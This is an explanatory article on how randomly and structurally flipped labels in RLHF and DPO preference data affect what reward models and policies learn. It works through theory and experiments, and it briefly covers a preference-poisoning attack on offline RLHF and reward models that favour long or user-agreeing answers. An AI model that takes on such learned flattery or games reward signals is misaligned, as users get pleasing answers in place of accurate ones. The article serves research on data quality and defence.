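# Random and structured flips in preference data, and what models learn from each

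## What is a flipped preference label, and where do flips come from?

Preference data is one of the main tools developers use to shape how AI assistants behave. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, reads a prompt and two possible responses and records which response is better. Developers collect many thousands of these records and train a language model on them, a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the records are wrong. The effect of these errors depends on how many there are and whether they occur at random or repeatedly in similar comparisons.

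*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgments of AI responses. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered only with the name Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater correctly preferred GPT-4's response, since Zuma left office in 2018. The prompt, the two responses and the label recording the rater's choice make up a preference pair. In the flipped version, the prompt and responses are the same, but the label marks the Zuma answer as better.

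### How the labels enter training

The usual route goes through a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers typically build one by removing the final output layer of a pretrained language model and adding a layer that produces a score. Raters supply comparisons, though, and no scores, so fitting the model requires an assumption about how scores give rise to labels. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it states:

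P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The log-odds of preferring A over B equal A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring A, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. As Liu and colleagues note, only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no probability.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

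loss = −log σ(r(x, labeled winner) − r(x, labeled loser))

Suppose the reward model already scores the Ramaphosa answer two points above the Zuma answer. With the correct label, the loss is 0.13 and the pair has little further effect. With the flipped label, the loss is 2.13 and the pair pushes on the score gap about seven times as hard, in the wrong direction. A flip therefore does more harm than a missing data point. The formula doesn't allow for mistaken labels, and the update is largest when the label contradicts what the model has learned so far.

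Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy (the language model itself) to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, set the two losses side by side, and they have the same form. DPO merely puts another quantity in the place of the score:

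β · log(probability of the response under the policy / its probability under the starting model)

Here β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. A flipped label in DPO therefore changes the assistant directly, by raising the probability of the Zuma answer relative to the Ramaphosa one.

### Wrong by what standard?

A preference label can be wrong only relative to some standard. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) study comparisons of simulated robots' movements, and their standard is a hypothetical oracle that knows the true reward. They define a noise function N(A, B) as the probability that the teacher's label for movements A and B differs from the oracle's. Flips are random if N is the same for every pair and structured if it varies with the pair.

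Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They model labeling as a true preference followed by a possible flip. If p is the probability that a rater truly prefers A, and ε is the probability of a flip for this pair, the recorded label favors A with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). When p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, this probability is 0.74.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater sometimes picks the lower-scoring response without any outside interference. This happens 12% of the time when the scores differ by 2, and nearly half the time when they are almost equal. Whether these choices count as flips depends on the definition. Xu and colleagues treat them as part of human intention and use "flip" only for what distraction or tampering adds afterward. If any label for the worse response counts as a flip, the Bradley-Terry model already includes flips, and they are structured because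 they are frequent on near-ties and rare on clear cases.

Outside simulations, no oracle gives the correct label, and raters can disagree for good reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several raters per pair. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, it found raters on opposite sides in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other 53, and it is hard to call either preference a mistake. Another prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes the virtues of the database and the other opens a command prompt, and both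 are fair readings of the request. Factual or other errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of the sampled disagreements.

A dissenting label is an error when the dataset's intended standard determines which answer is better. A vote for the 356-word necklace answer is a flip if the instructions ask raters to favor concise answers, but an ordinary opinion if the dataset is meant to record what people like. The South African pair is easier to judge because the question has a factual answer.

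Some labels also don't reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They looked at 44 cases in which one person had rated identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no basis for a stable preference. The sample is small and was selected for inconsistency, so it can't show how common such cases are in preference data generally. If someone turned such scores into a preference pair, it would be odd to call the label either correct or flipped.

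### What the flip probability depends on

Random flips, the simplest kind, are equally likely to affect any pair, as when a rater accidentally clicks the wrong response. Researchers also create them deliberately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the two responses in each training pair with the same probability, independently of the other pairs, at rates from 5% to 30%. This method is easy to control, but the data may already contain errors before the swaps. If 6% of the labels were already wrong, swapping 20% at random would leave 23.6% wrong rather than 26%, because some swaps correct existing errors.

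Other flips depend on the responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common cases: long answers that look more helpful than they are, and fluent wrong answers that beat correct ones. These flips are directional. A rater who prefers long answers makes errors only on pairs where the better response is shorter, so every error favors the longer response.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues measured this kind of tilt in 2,500 examples from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one response used list-style formatting, the label favored it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Neither number is a flip rate, since a list is sometimes the better answer. The researchers also asked people to judge pairs rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. The reward models disagreed with the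 human majority least often on list formatting, in roughly 15% of cases, and in more than half of cases on jargon and vagueness. Much of the tilt toward lists may therefore reflect what people actually prefer.

Flips can depend on the responses without favoring a particular kind of response, mainly when the two are nearly tied. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows a pair from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program. Ten reward models scored the two 0.0027 points apart on average. If one is better, raters will often miss it, but there is no reason to expect their mistakes to favor one kind of response. Li and colleagues build several artificial versions of this: flips that become more likely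 as two movements grow more alike, and flips limited to the pairs that the current reward model scores closest together.

The term "instance-dependent", common in this literature, covers both directional and non-directional flips. Xu and colleagues predict each pair's flip probability from features such as the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths. A model using these features can represent that raters err more when the lengths differ a lot, but not that they err toward the longer response, because the features are the same whichever response is longer.

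Flips may also depend on the prompt or situation. If a user asks, "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" (a test query from Bharadwaj and colleagues), a rater who would choose a balanced answer to a neutral question about art may choose the answer that agrees with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that responses matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred in existing preference data. These flips are also directional, whereas a difficult mathematics prompt might just leave the rater guessing.

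The last source of flips is the rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who label under sustained stress begin to reward different things, a hypothesis they plan to test but have not yet measured. They reason that if each rater's state varies independently around a stable preference, the shifts act like extra noise and average out with more labels, but more labels do not help if working conditions push many raters the same way. There is some evidence that unreliable raters can be biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did.

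These sources overlap in practice. A tired rater may judge responses by their length instead of their quality, so the flip depends on both the rater and the response.

### How many labels are wrong?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated error rates for five public datasets.

| Dataset | Labels from | Items | Flagged | Share |
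|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |

The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that implements the method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt and Jiang, 2019). Roughly, it compares each recorded label with a classifier's predicted probabilities and counts the cases where the classifier confidently predicts a different label.

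The 39% for HH-RLHF is probably not the share of flipped pairs. The figure of 321,600 is exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that the tool judged each response separately as good or bad. A decent response that lost to a slightly better one could then be flagged even though the pair was labeled correctly. This may also partly explain why the two datasets built from comparisons come out so much worse than the other three, which have absolute ratings.

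Other methods give different figures for the same data, and the choice of method can even change which dataset looks cleaner. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that the average score gap contradicted the label for about 25% of the training pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) reports the same 25% with a single reward model and uses the reversed labels as ground truth for its experiments. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had an AI model judge a random sample of the training pairs, and the model found fault with 14.9% of them. These estimates are lower than the table's, but for UltraFeedback the alternative estimate is higher. The table gives 6%, while *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes an independently trained reward model that agreed with only about 75% of the recorded orderings.

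All of these methods measure conflict between a label and a model's judgment, and conflict has several causes. The model tends toward majority taste, so a rater's sincere preference for the short necklace answer may look like an error. Near-ties also cause conflict. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel validation pairs, it agreed with 95.6% of the labels that the reward models most strongly supported and 16.4% of those they most strongly contradicted. Where the score gap was near zero, it agreed with 54.4%, little better than chance. Judges also differ among themselves. Song and colleagues had three AI models from different companies audit the HH-RLHF test pairs, and any two of them agreed on only 60% to 68% of the pairs, mostly because some marked labels wrong more often than others.

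The opposite danger, undercounting flips, gets less attention. If the judging model has the same bias toward length as the raters, it will rate a flip toward the longer response as correct, and the estimate won't count it. The estimate is then most likely to miss directional flips.

Knowing exactly how many labels are flipped doesn't show whether the flips are random or structured. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs where the longer response is truly better in half, 2,000 flipped labels give a flip rate of 20% wherever they fall. If the flips are random, the longer response is still labeled better in about 5,000 pairs. If they all fall on pairs where the shorter response is better, that number rises to 7,000. If they all fall on the closest calls, it stays near 5,000 and the clear cases keep their correct labels. Northcutt and Jiang's method can't distinguish these patterns because it assumes that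 the chance of an error depends only on the true label. Distinguishing them requires separate flip rates for different kinds of pairs, starting with those where the shorter response is better.

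## What does theory say a model learns from each kind of flip?

Most of the theory starts with an idealized model that can fit any pattern and has unlimited data. Such a model learns whatever preferences the labels record, whether or not anyone holds them. If 73% of the labels on some kind of pair favor one response, the model predicts a 73% chance that this response is preferred. Finding the effect of a flip pattern then mostly means computing the preferences the labels record and comparing them with the true ones. Limited data and less flexible models both make the effect harder to work out.

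### Random flips shrink every preference

For random flips, the flip probability ε in the formula from Xu and colleagues is the same for every pair. With p again standing for the true preference probability, *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which estimates flip rates from recorded comparisons, rearranges the formula as

recorded probability = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the flips do:

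recorded probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

Random flips at a uniform rate multiply every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor. At a flip rate of 20%, the factor is 0.6, so a 60% preference becomes 56%, an 88% preference becomes 73%, and a tie stays a tie. Every majority stays the same if the flip rate is below one half and reverses if it is above. At exactly one half, each label is equally likely to favor either response.

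A 20% flip rate produces exactly the same data as an 80% flip rate with the opposite preferences, so the labels alone can't show whether the flip rate is above or below one half. Anyone estimating the rate therefore has to assume that most labels are right, which is why *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* treats it as identifiable only below one half.

Random flips mainly increase the amount of data needed. Suppose raters truly prefer A 60% of the time, and a developer wants enough comparisons to put the recorded share two standard errors above 50%. With no flipped labels, the developer needs about 100 comparisons. With 20% of labels flipped, the expected recorded share falls to 56%, and the developer needs about 278. With 40% flipped, the share falls to 52%, and the number rises to 2,500. In general, flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the number of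 comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

Guarantees are also weaker when preferences are less clear. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds a reward model's regret, which is the true reward lost by always choosing the response the model scores highest. The bound grows with the cube root of the model's squared error if nothing is known about how clear the preferences are, but comes close to the squared error itself if the best response wins by a clear majority on nearly every prompt. Leaving constants aside, a squared error of 0.001 allows a regret of 0.1 in the first case and about 0.001 in the second. The theorem has no separate term for flips, but random flips move every recorded majority closer to an even split.

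### Shrunken gaps no longer add up

Random flips also distort the scores, though less obviously. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a true gap of 2 (an 88% preference) becomes 73%, or a gap of 0.99. A true gap of 4 (98%) becomes 79%, or a gap of 1.32. However good a response is, about 20% of the labels will go against it, so no recorded gap can exceed 1.39.

Gaps between scores should add up, so if A is 2 points above B and B is 2 points above C, A is 4 points above C. The recorded gaps are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, which no three scores can produce because the first two gaps sum to 1.98. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put A 0.79 above B and B 0.79 above C. These scores predict that A beats B and B beats C 69% of the time, and that A beats C 83% of the time. In the labels, those rates are 73% and 79%. The fitted scores therefore rank the three correctly but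 match none of the recorded rates.

Random flips can even change the ranking of responses when raters compare only some of the pairs. Suppose raters compare response D only with a poor response W, which is 5 points worse. Flips shrink that gap to 1.36. Raters compare response E only with a middling response M, which is 2 points worse, and they also compare M with W, which is 2 points worse than M. Flips shrink each of these gaps to 0.99, so the fitted scores put E 1.97 above W and D only 1.36 above it. The reward model therefore ranks E above D, although D is actually 1 point better. Random flips preserve the majority preference on each pair that raters compared, but not necessarily the whole ranking. A corrected loss that includes the flip rate avoids this problem if developers know the rate.

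### The same 20% in different places

Return to the dataset in which the longer response is truly better in half of the pairs, with 20% of its labels flipped.

If the flips are random, two equally good responses remain tied, whatever their lengths. The model learns weaker preferences than it should but no new ones.

Suppose instead that all the flips fall on one fifth of the prompts, for example every request for medical advice. Every label there is reversed, so an 88% preference becomes 12% and a score gap of 2 becomes −2. Preferences on the other prompts don't change. The model learns the reversed preference as confidently as it would have learned the correct one, and more data makes it more confident. Pooling all the prompts hides the reversal, because pairs with a true 88% preference still show 73% agreement with the truth across the whole dataset, the same as under random flips.

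The flips can also all favor the longer response. If 40% of the correct labels for the shorter response flip and none of the others do, the overall flip rate is again 20%. Labels for two equally good responses should split 50 to 50, but these flips change the split to 70 to 30 in favor of the longer one. In log-odds, this gives the longer response a score bonus of 0.85 for length alone.

| Where the flips fall | Tie | 88% prefer the longer response | 88% prefer the shorter response |
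|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Stays 50–50 | 73% for longer | 73% for shorter |
| One fifth of prompts (on those prompts) | Stays 50–50 | 12% for longer | 12% for shorter |
| 40% of labels for the shorter response | 70% for longer | 93% for longer | 53% for shorter |

The bonus varies between pairs and does the most damage when the shorter response is better. When the longer response is truly 2 points better, the flips add 0.56 to its lead. When the shorter response is 2 points better, they subtract 1.89 from its lead, leaving it barely ahead. If the shorter response is better by less than 1.61 points, most of the recorded labels prefer the longer one.

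Flips confined to close calls do less harm. If half the labels flip on the closest 40% of pairs, the model learns nothing from those pairs, but it acquires no bias and still learns the clear preferences at full strength.

### Why one half is the threshold

The formula for random flips extends to flip rates that vary. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study labels that flip with a probability f(x) depending on the example x. For preference data, x is a prompt with its two responses, and f(x) is the chance of a flip whichever response the rater truly preferred. They show that

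recorded probability(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) · (p(x) − 1/2)

This is the random-flip formula with a flip rate f(x) that depends on the pair instead of one global rate. If f(x) is below one half for every pair, the response more likely to win under the clean labels is also more likely to win under the flipped labels. The best classifier always picks the likelier winner, so the best classifier for the flipped labels is also the best for the clean labels.

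This result depends on the flip rate at each prompt, not the average across the dataset. A dataset with 45% of its labels flipped on every prompt meets the condition, but one with only 5% flipped overall fails it if those flips cover every label on 5% of the prompts. On those prompts 1 − 2f(x) is −1, so the best classifier for the recorded labels is the worst one for the true preferences. Similarly, the DPO loss that Xu and colleagues derive gives no weight to a pair with an estimated flip probability of 0.5, and trains against the pair's recorded label when the estimate is above 0.5.

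As the highest local flip rate, ρ, rises, a good fit to flipped labels also guarantees less about accuracy on clean ones. Menon and colleagues prove that a classifier's excess error (its error beyond the best achievable) on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on flipped labels. If the classifier's excess error on flipped labels is one percentage point, its excess error on clean labels is at most 1.7 points when ρ is 20%, and at most 10 points when ρ is 45%.

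Flips can leave the majority preference correct on each pair but change which preferences look stronger. In one counterexample from Menon and colleagues, the flip probability is half the true preference probability, so strong preferences in one direction are flipped most often. A 75% preference then appears as 56%, and a 95% preference as 52%. Both majorities are still correct, but the stronger preference now looks weaker. This matters for a reward model, whose scores are meant to show how much better a response is. The preferences keep their order of strength if flips are most common on close calls and equally likely in both directions, a pattern they consider reasonable for human labeling.

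### Directional flips can cross the threshold early

The one-half result doesn't cover the length example, because only labels that favor the shorter response are flipped, so the flips depend on which response the rater truly preferred. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) handles this case with two flip rates, one for each true label, and requires only that they add up to less than 1.

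To apply their result to preference data, list the longer response first in every pair. Let ρ₋ be the rate at which "shorter wins" turns into "longer wins", and ρ₊ the rate of the opposite error. The best classifier for the recorded labels then picks the longer response whenever the true probability that it wins exceeds

(1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

This equals one half when the two rates are equal, and 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, when ρ₋ = 0.4 and ρ₊ = 0. In the second case, the model will choose the longer response unless more than five sixths of raters truly prefer the shorter one, even though no pair in the dataset has a flip rate above 40%.

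Whether this breaks the one-half rule depends on what counts as a flip. Suppose 60% of raters truly prefer the shorter response. After 40% of their labels flip, only 36% of the labels favor it. If a flip is a change to what the rater meant, only 24% of the labels on this pair flipped, and the rule fails. If any label for the worse response counts as wrong, 64% are wrong and the rule holds, but it is then nearly a tautology, because a majority of labels is right exactly when fewer than half are wrong. In practice, sincere disagreement makes it easier for directional flips to change the majority, since on a near-tie a small share of flips in one direction is enough.

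Natarajan and colleagues also show that moving the cut-off restores the correct choices. In the length example, the flips moved ties to a recorded probability of 70%, so the model should favor the longer response only when that probability exceeds 70%. Setting the cut-off this way requires knowing the two flip rates, which can't be determined from the labels alone. A 70–30 record in favor of length could come from raters who mildly prefer long answers, or from ties plus directional flips. Im and Grigas (2023) show in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that this difficulty leads to a general limit. When flips may depend on both the example and its true label, no method using only flipped data can guarantee an error below a floor proportional to the average flip rate. Guaranteeing a lower error requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

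### When the model is too simple

All the results about surviving majorities assume a model that can learn a separate preference for each kind of pair. Suppose instead that a reward model can learn only one general preference about length. The shorter response is truly better on 60% of prompts, the longer one is better on the other 40%, and raters always agree. The model does best by preferring shorter responses, which is right on 60% of prompts. If one third of the labels are then flipped on the prompts where the shorter response is better, the overall flip rate is 20% and the highest local rate is 33%, well under one half. But the labels now favor the longer response 60% of the time, so the model learns to prefer longer responses. A model that could distinguish the two kinds of prompt would get both right.

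Menon and colleagues explain this by how flips change the weight of each example. For one simple loss function, flips multiply an example's weight by 1 − 2f(x), where f(x) is the local flip rate. In the length-only model, prompts with a local flip rate of one third therefore keep one third of their weight. Their 60% share then counts as only 20 points, compared with 40 for the other prompts, which is enough to reverse which group the model favors when it must compromise between them.

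The failure can occur only when no function the model can represent reproduces every true preference. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses this condition in a theorem about learning rewards from comparisons of trajectories, such as attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. The theorem assumes that some reward function matches all the clean labels and that the loss is symmetric, meaning that its values for a label and its opposite add up to a constant. The best reward function is then the same with or without flips, even if the flip rate varies arbitrarily from pair to pair, provided that it stays below one half.

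The standard Bradley-Terry loss isn't symmetric, meaning that the losses for the two possible labels don't add up to a constant. Their sum is 1.39 at a score gap of 0, 2.25 at a gap of 2, and 4.04 at a gap of 4. Large gaps therefore increase the loss when some labels contradict them, and training shrinks them. Even random flips can severely harm a restricted model. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio, who constructed worst-case data on which linear models trained with a broad family of convex losses do little better than guessing once random flips are present.

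### How single flips add up during training

Training changes a model in small steps, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of each step. Every preference pair contributes to that gradient. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how one flip changes a pair's contribution in log-linear DPO. This is a simplified version of DPO in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features, such as its length, and training adjusts only the weight on each feature.

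Let s be the probability that the model currently gives to the correct label. With that label in place, the pair pushes the weights toward the better response with strength 1 − s. With the flipped label, it pushes toward the worse response with strength s. The difference is always (1 − s) + s = 1, whatever the model has learned so far. The theorem therefore has a simple form:

change in the gradient from one flip = β × (features of the original winner − features of the original loser)

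Training steps go against the gradient, so each flip shifts the update toward the response that originally lost by a fixed amount, and the shifts from multiple flips add up.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of them flipped, and the length feature differs by 1 within each pair. If the flips are random and length is unrelated to quality, about 1,000 flips favor the longer response and about 1,000 favor the shorter one, with a typical imbalance of around 45, the square root of 2,000. If every flip favors the longer response, the imbalance is 2,000. With a hundred times as much data, the random imbalance grows only to about 450, while the aligned one reaches 200,000. (Both figures should be multiplied by β.) As the dataset grows, the random imbalance becomes negligible relative to its size, while the aligned imbalance stays proportional to it.

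Random flips don't cancel on features that matter. Suppose the better response is the more accurate one in 90% of these pairs, and the two responses in each pair again differ in accuracy by 1. Of 2,000 random flips, about 1,800 push against accuracy and 200 push toward it, a net push of 1,600 against accuracy. At the start of training s is one half for every pair, so the clean labels push toward accuracy with a net strength of 4,000. Subtracting 1,600 leaves 2,400, or 0.6 of the original, which is the factor 1 − 2ε again. Random flips weaken what the model learns from the clean labels, whereas aligned flips can teach it a preference that those labels don't contain.

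Yang and colleagues prove a similar identity for reward models that are linear in fixed features. For more general policies, the exact shift depends on the model's current state, because the features change during training. Adding up fixed vectors therefore only roughly predicts what happens in a full language model.

Simulations support the distinction between weakening a model's learned preferences and changing their direction. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) generated preferences from a known set of feature weights and trained plain DPO on labels with 10% to 40% flipped. With random flips, the learned weights pointed 0.383 radians (22 degrees) away from the true ones on average. With flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference, the angle was 0.591 radians (34 degrees). With correct labels, it was about 9 degrees in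 both designs. Total error, which also counts weights that are too small, was similar for the two kinds of flip, at 0.632 for random flips and 0.666 for feature-dependent ones. Luo and colleagues note that plain DPO finds the right direction, given enough data, when flips are independent of the features and the features are symmetrically distributed. Flips that depend on the features can prevent this even when they affect a minority of labels.

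### What the bounds for finite data assume

Most of the results so far assume unlimited data or describe the exact minimum of the loss, but developers usually fine-tune a model for a limited number of steps on a limited dataset. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes this situation for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantity.

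Their theorem concerns random flips. It says that if the two kinds of example in the data are sufficiently concentrated and well separated, the error on new pairs stays close to zero until the flip rate gets near one half. The bound on the error is

constant × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

Here d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation, and γ measures how tightly the examples of each kind cluster. The bound holds only if the flip rate is below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N) for N training examples, but the rate doesn't appear in the bound itself. When the clusters are looser or closer together, the data required to keep the error low grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. Flips therefore require extra data in this model of training, as they did in the simple 60–40 calculation.

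The assumptions are fairly strong. Each prompt belongs to one of two equally large groups, and the same two single-token responses are ranked in opposite order in the two groups. Each group's internal representations spread evenly around a central direction, and training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Im and Li checked the clustering assumption on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the representations had nearly equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their group's center. This supports tight clustering, but it doesn't test whether the spread is even in all directions.

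Im and Li fine-tuned the model on flipped labels from Anthropic's persona datasets, collections of statements that express a given trait. As predicted, the model stayed accurate at higher flip rates on the trait whose groups were better separated. The group centers were 18.3 units apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions".

Their analysis also covers one mild kind of structured flip. In what they call uncertain data, labels become more random as the true scores get closer, and nearly the same bounds apply. Im and Li also remark that if each example has its own flip probability, the theorem should still apply with the average rate in place of ε. This is plausible when the rates are unrelated to the model's representations, but it can't hold for every pattern. Suppose the two groups are the same size, their central directions are at right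 angles, and 60% of the labels flip in one group and none in the other. Because the directions don't overlap, the model's score for each group early in training depends on that group's labels. Most labels in the first group are wrong, so the model learns the wrong preference for half of all prompts, even though the average flip rate is only 30%.

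## At the same flip rate, which kind does more damage?

In experiments at the same flip rate, some structured flips ruin training that random flips only slow down, while others do far less harm than random flips. The effects of random flips are easier to predict, and most early experiments used them.

### Why random flips barely lower accuracy

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped a random share of the labels in four public datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and trained reward models on them. They report that performance held up until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels, both on held-out pairs from the same datasets and on RewardBench, a standard collection of test comparisons for reward models. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on the held-out pairs, and more than 90% in 13 of the 16 combinations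 of model and dataset.

Measuring the share of accuracy a model keeps understates the damage, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost 7 of the 20 percentage points by which it beat chance.

Accuracy also misses most of the effect of random flips. It depends only on which response scores higher, and random flips mainly shrink the gap between the scores. At a flip rate of 30%, a gap of 2 falls to 0.63, but the better response still scores higher, so the pair still counts as correct. Accuracy starts to fall only when gaps become so small that chance imbalances in a limited dataset can reverse them.

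The predictions that Shen and colleagues recorded fit this account. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the better response would win moved toward one half for every model and dataset. They also measured calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, the average mismatch fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The original model was overconfident on these test pairs, and the flips made it less so. This kind of improvement has little value, though, because a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test but can't tell which response is better.

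*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the shrinkage directly in two reward models trained on HH-RLHF. The average score gap fell by half at a random flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and 33% for Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). Accuracy changed little at the 16% rate. At 10% flips, it fell by 0.9 percentage points, yet the models' preferences reversed on 11% of pairs. If Wu counted these reversals against a model trained on the original labels, about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the two changes nearly cancel in the accuracy figure.

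A developer who watches only accuracy could therefore miss a serious labeling problem. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by manually inspecting the data, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

One of Wu's findings complicates the claim that random flips teach nothing new. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were flipped, which leaves no information in the labels. Random flips can't have favored long responses. The pretrained model probably already had some tendency to score by length, which accounts for more of the variation in scores when there is nothing else to learn. The scores also vary much less at that flip rate, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that length adds more points.

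### What happens to the trained policy

Smaller score gaps needn't harm the policy. If every gap shrinks by half, a developer can halve the penalty for drifting from the starting model and get the same result. But rescaling can't fix errors in the reward model's ranking of responses, so the ranking is more important to test.

Wu tested how random flips affect a reward model's ranking by using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Only the ranking of the responses affects which one is picked. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 candidates and used the reward model trained on the original labels to judge the picks. The benefit of choosing from more candidates declined as the flip rate rose, and at 50% the picks were no better than random ones. Random flips had therefore damaged the ranking as well as the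 scale. Every reward model, including the one trained on half-flipped labels, still gave its own picks higher scores as N grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that selection was working.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) compared three kinds of flips at matched rates in DPO training. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true ones and trained a 770-million-parameter model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They measured performance by the trained model's win rate against the model it started from.

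The first kind of flip was random. The second came from drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable temperature, which made errors most common on close calls. The third came from adding random error to each response's true score and labeling the pair by the distorted scores, which also produces errors mainly on close calls.

All three kinds of flips did about the same harm at the same rate. Below a flip rate of 30%, flipping another 10 percentage points of the labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Policies trained with 45% of labels flipped still beat their starting model more than half the time, and training made them worse only at 50%.

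The theory of random flips predicts the steep fall near the end, because the number of comparisons needed to detect a preference quadruples as the flip rate rises from 40% to 45%. A dataset of fixed size can have enough comparisons to tolerate the early increases in flip rate but not the later ones.

Flips on close calls were no milder than random ones, which is more surprising. This may be partly because close calls alone can't produce high flip rates. Gao and colleagues had to raise the temperature to 8 to get 45% flips in the summarization task. At that temperature, even a pair 8 points apart gets the wrong label 27% of the time, which makes this kind of flip nearly random. Win rates also don't measure how much better the winning response is, so they can miss a difference in the size of mistakes.

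Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters and the type doesn't. Their experiment supports this only for the types they tried. Neither of their structured types favors any feature of the responses or raises the flip rate on any pair above one half, the threshold at which the majority preference reverses.

A newer experiment with larger models also found that this mild kind of structured flip mostly delays learning. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true rewards and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons. In one condition they drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of those labels contradicted the true ranking, mostly on close pairs. They then measured the true reward gained by best-of-N selection from up to 8,192 responses.

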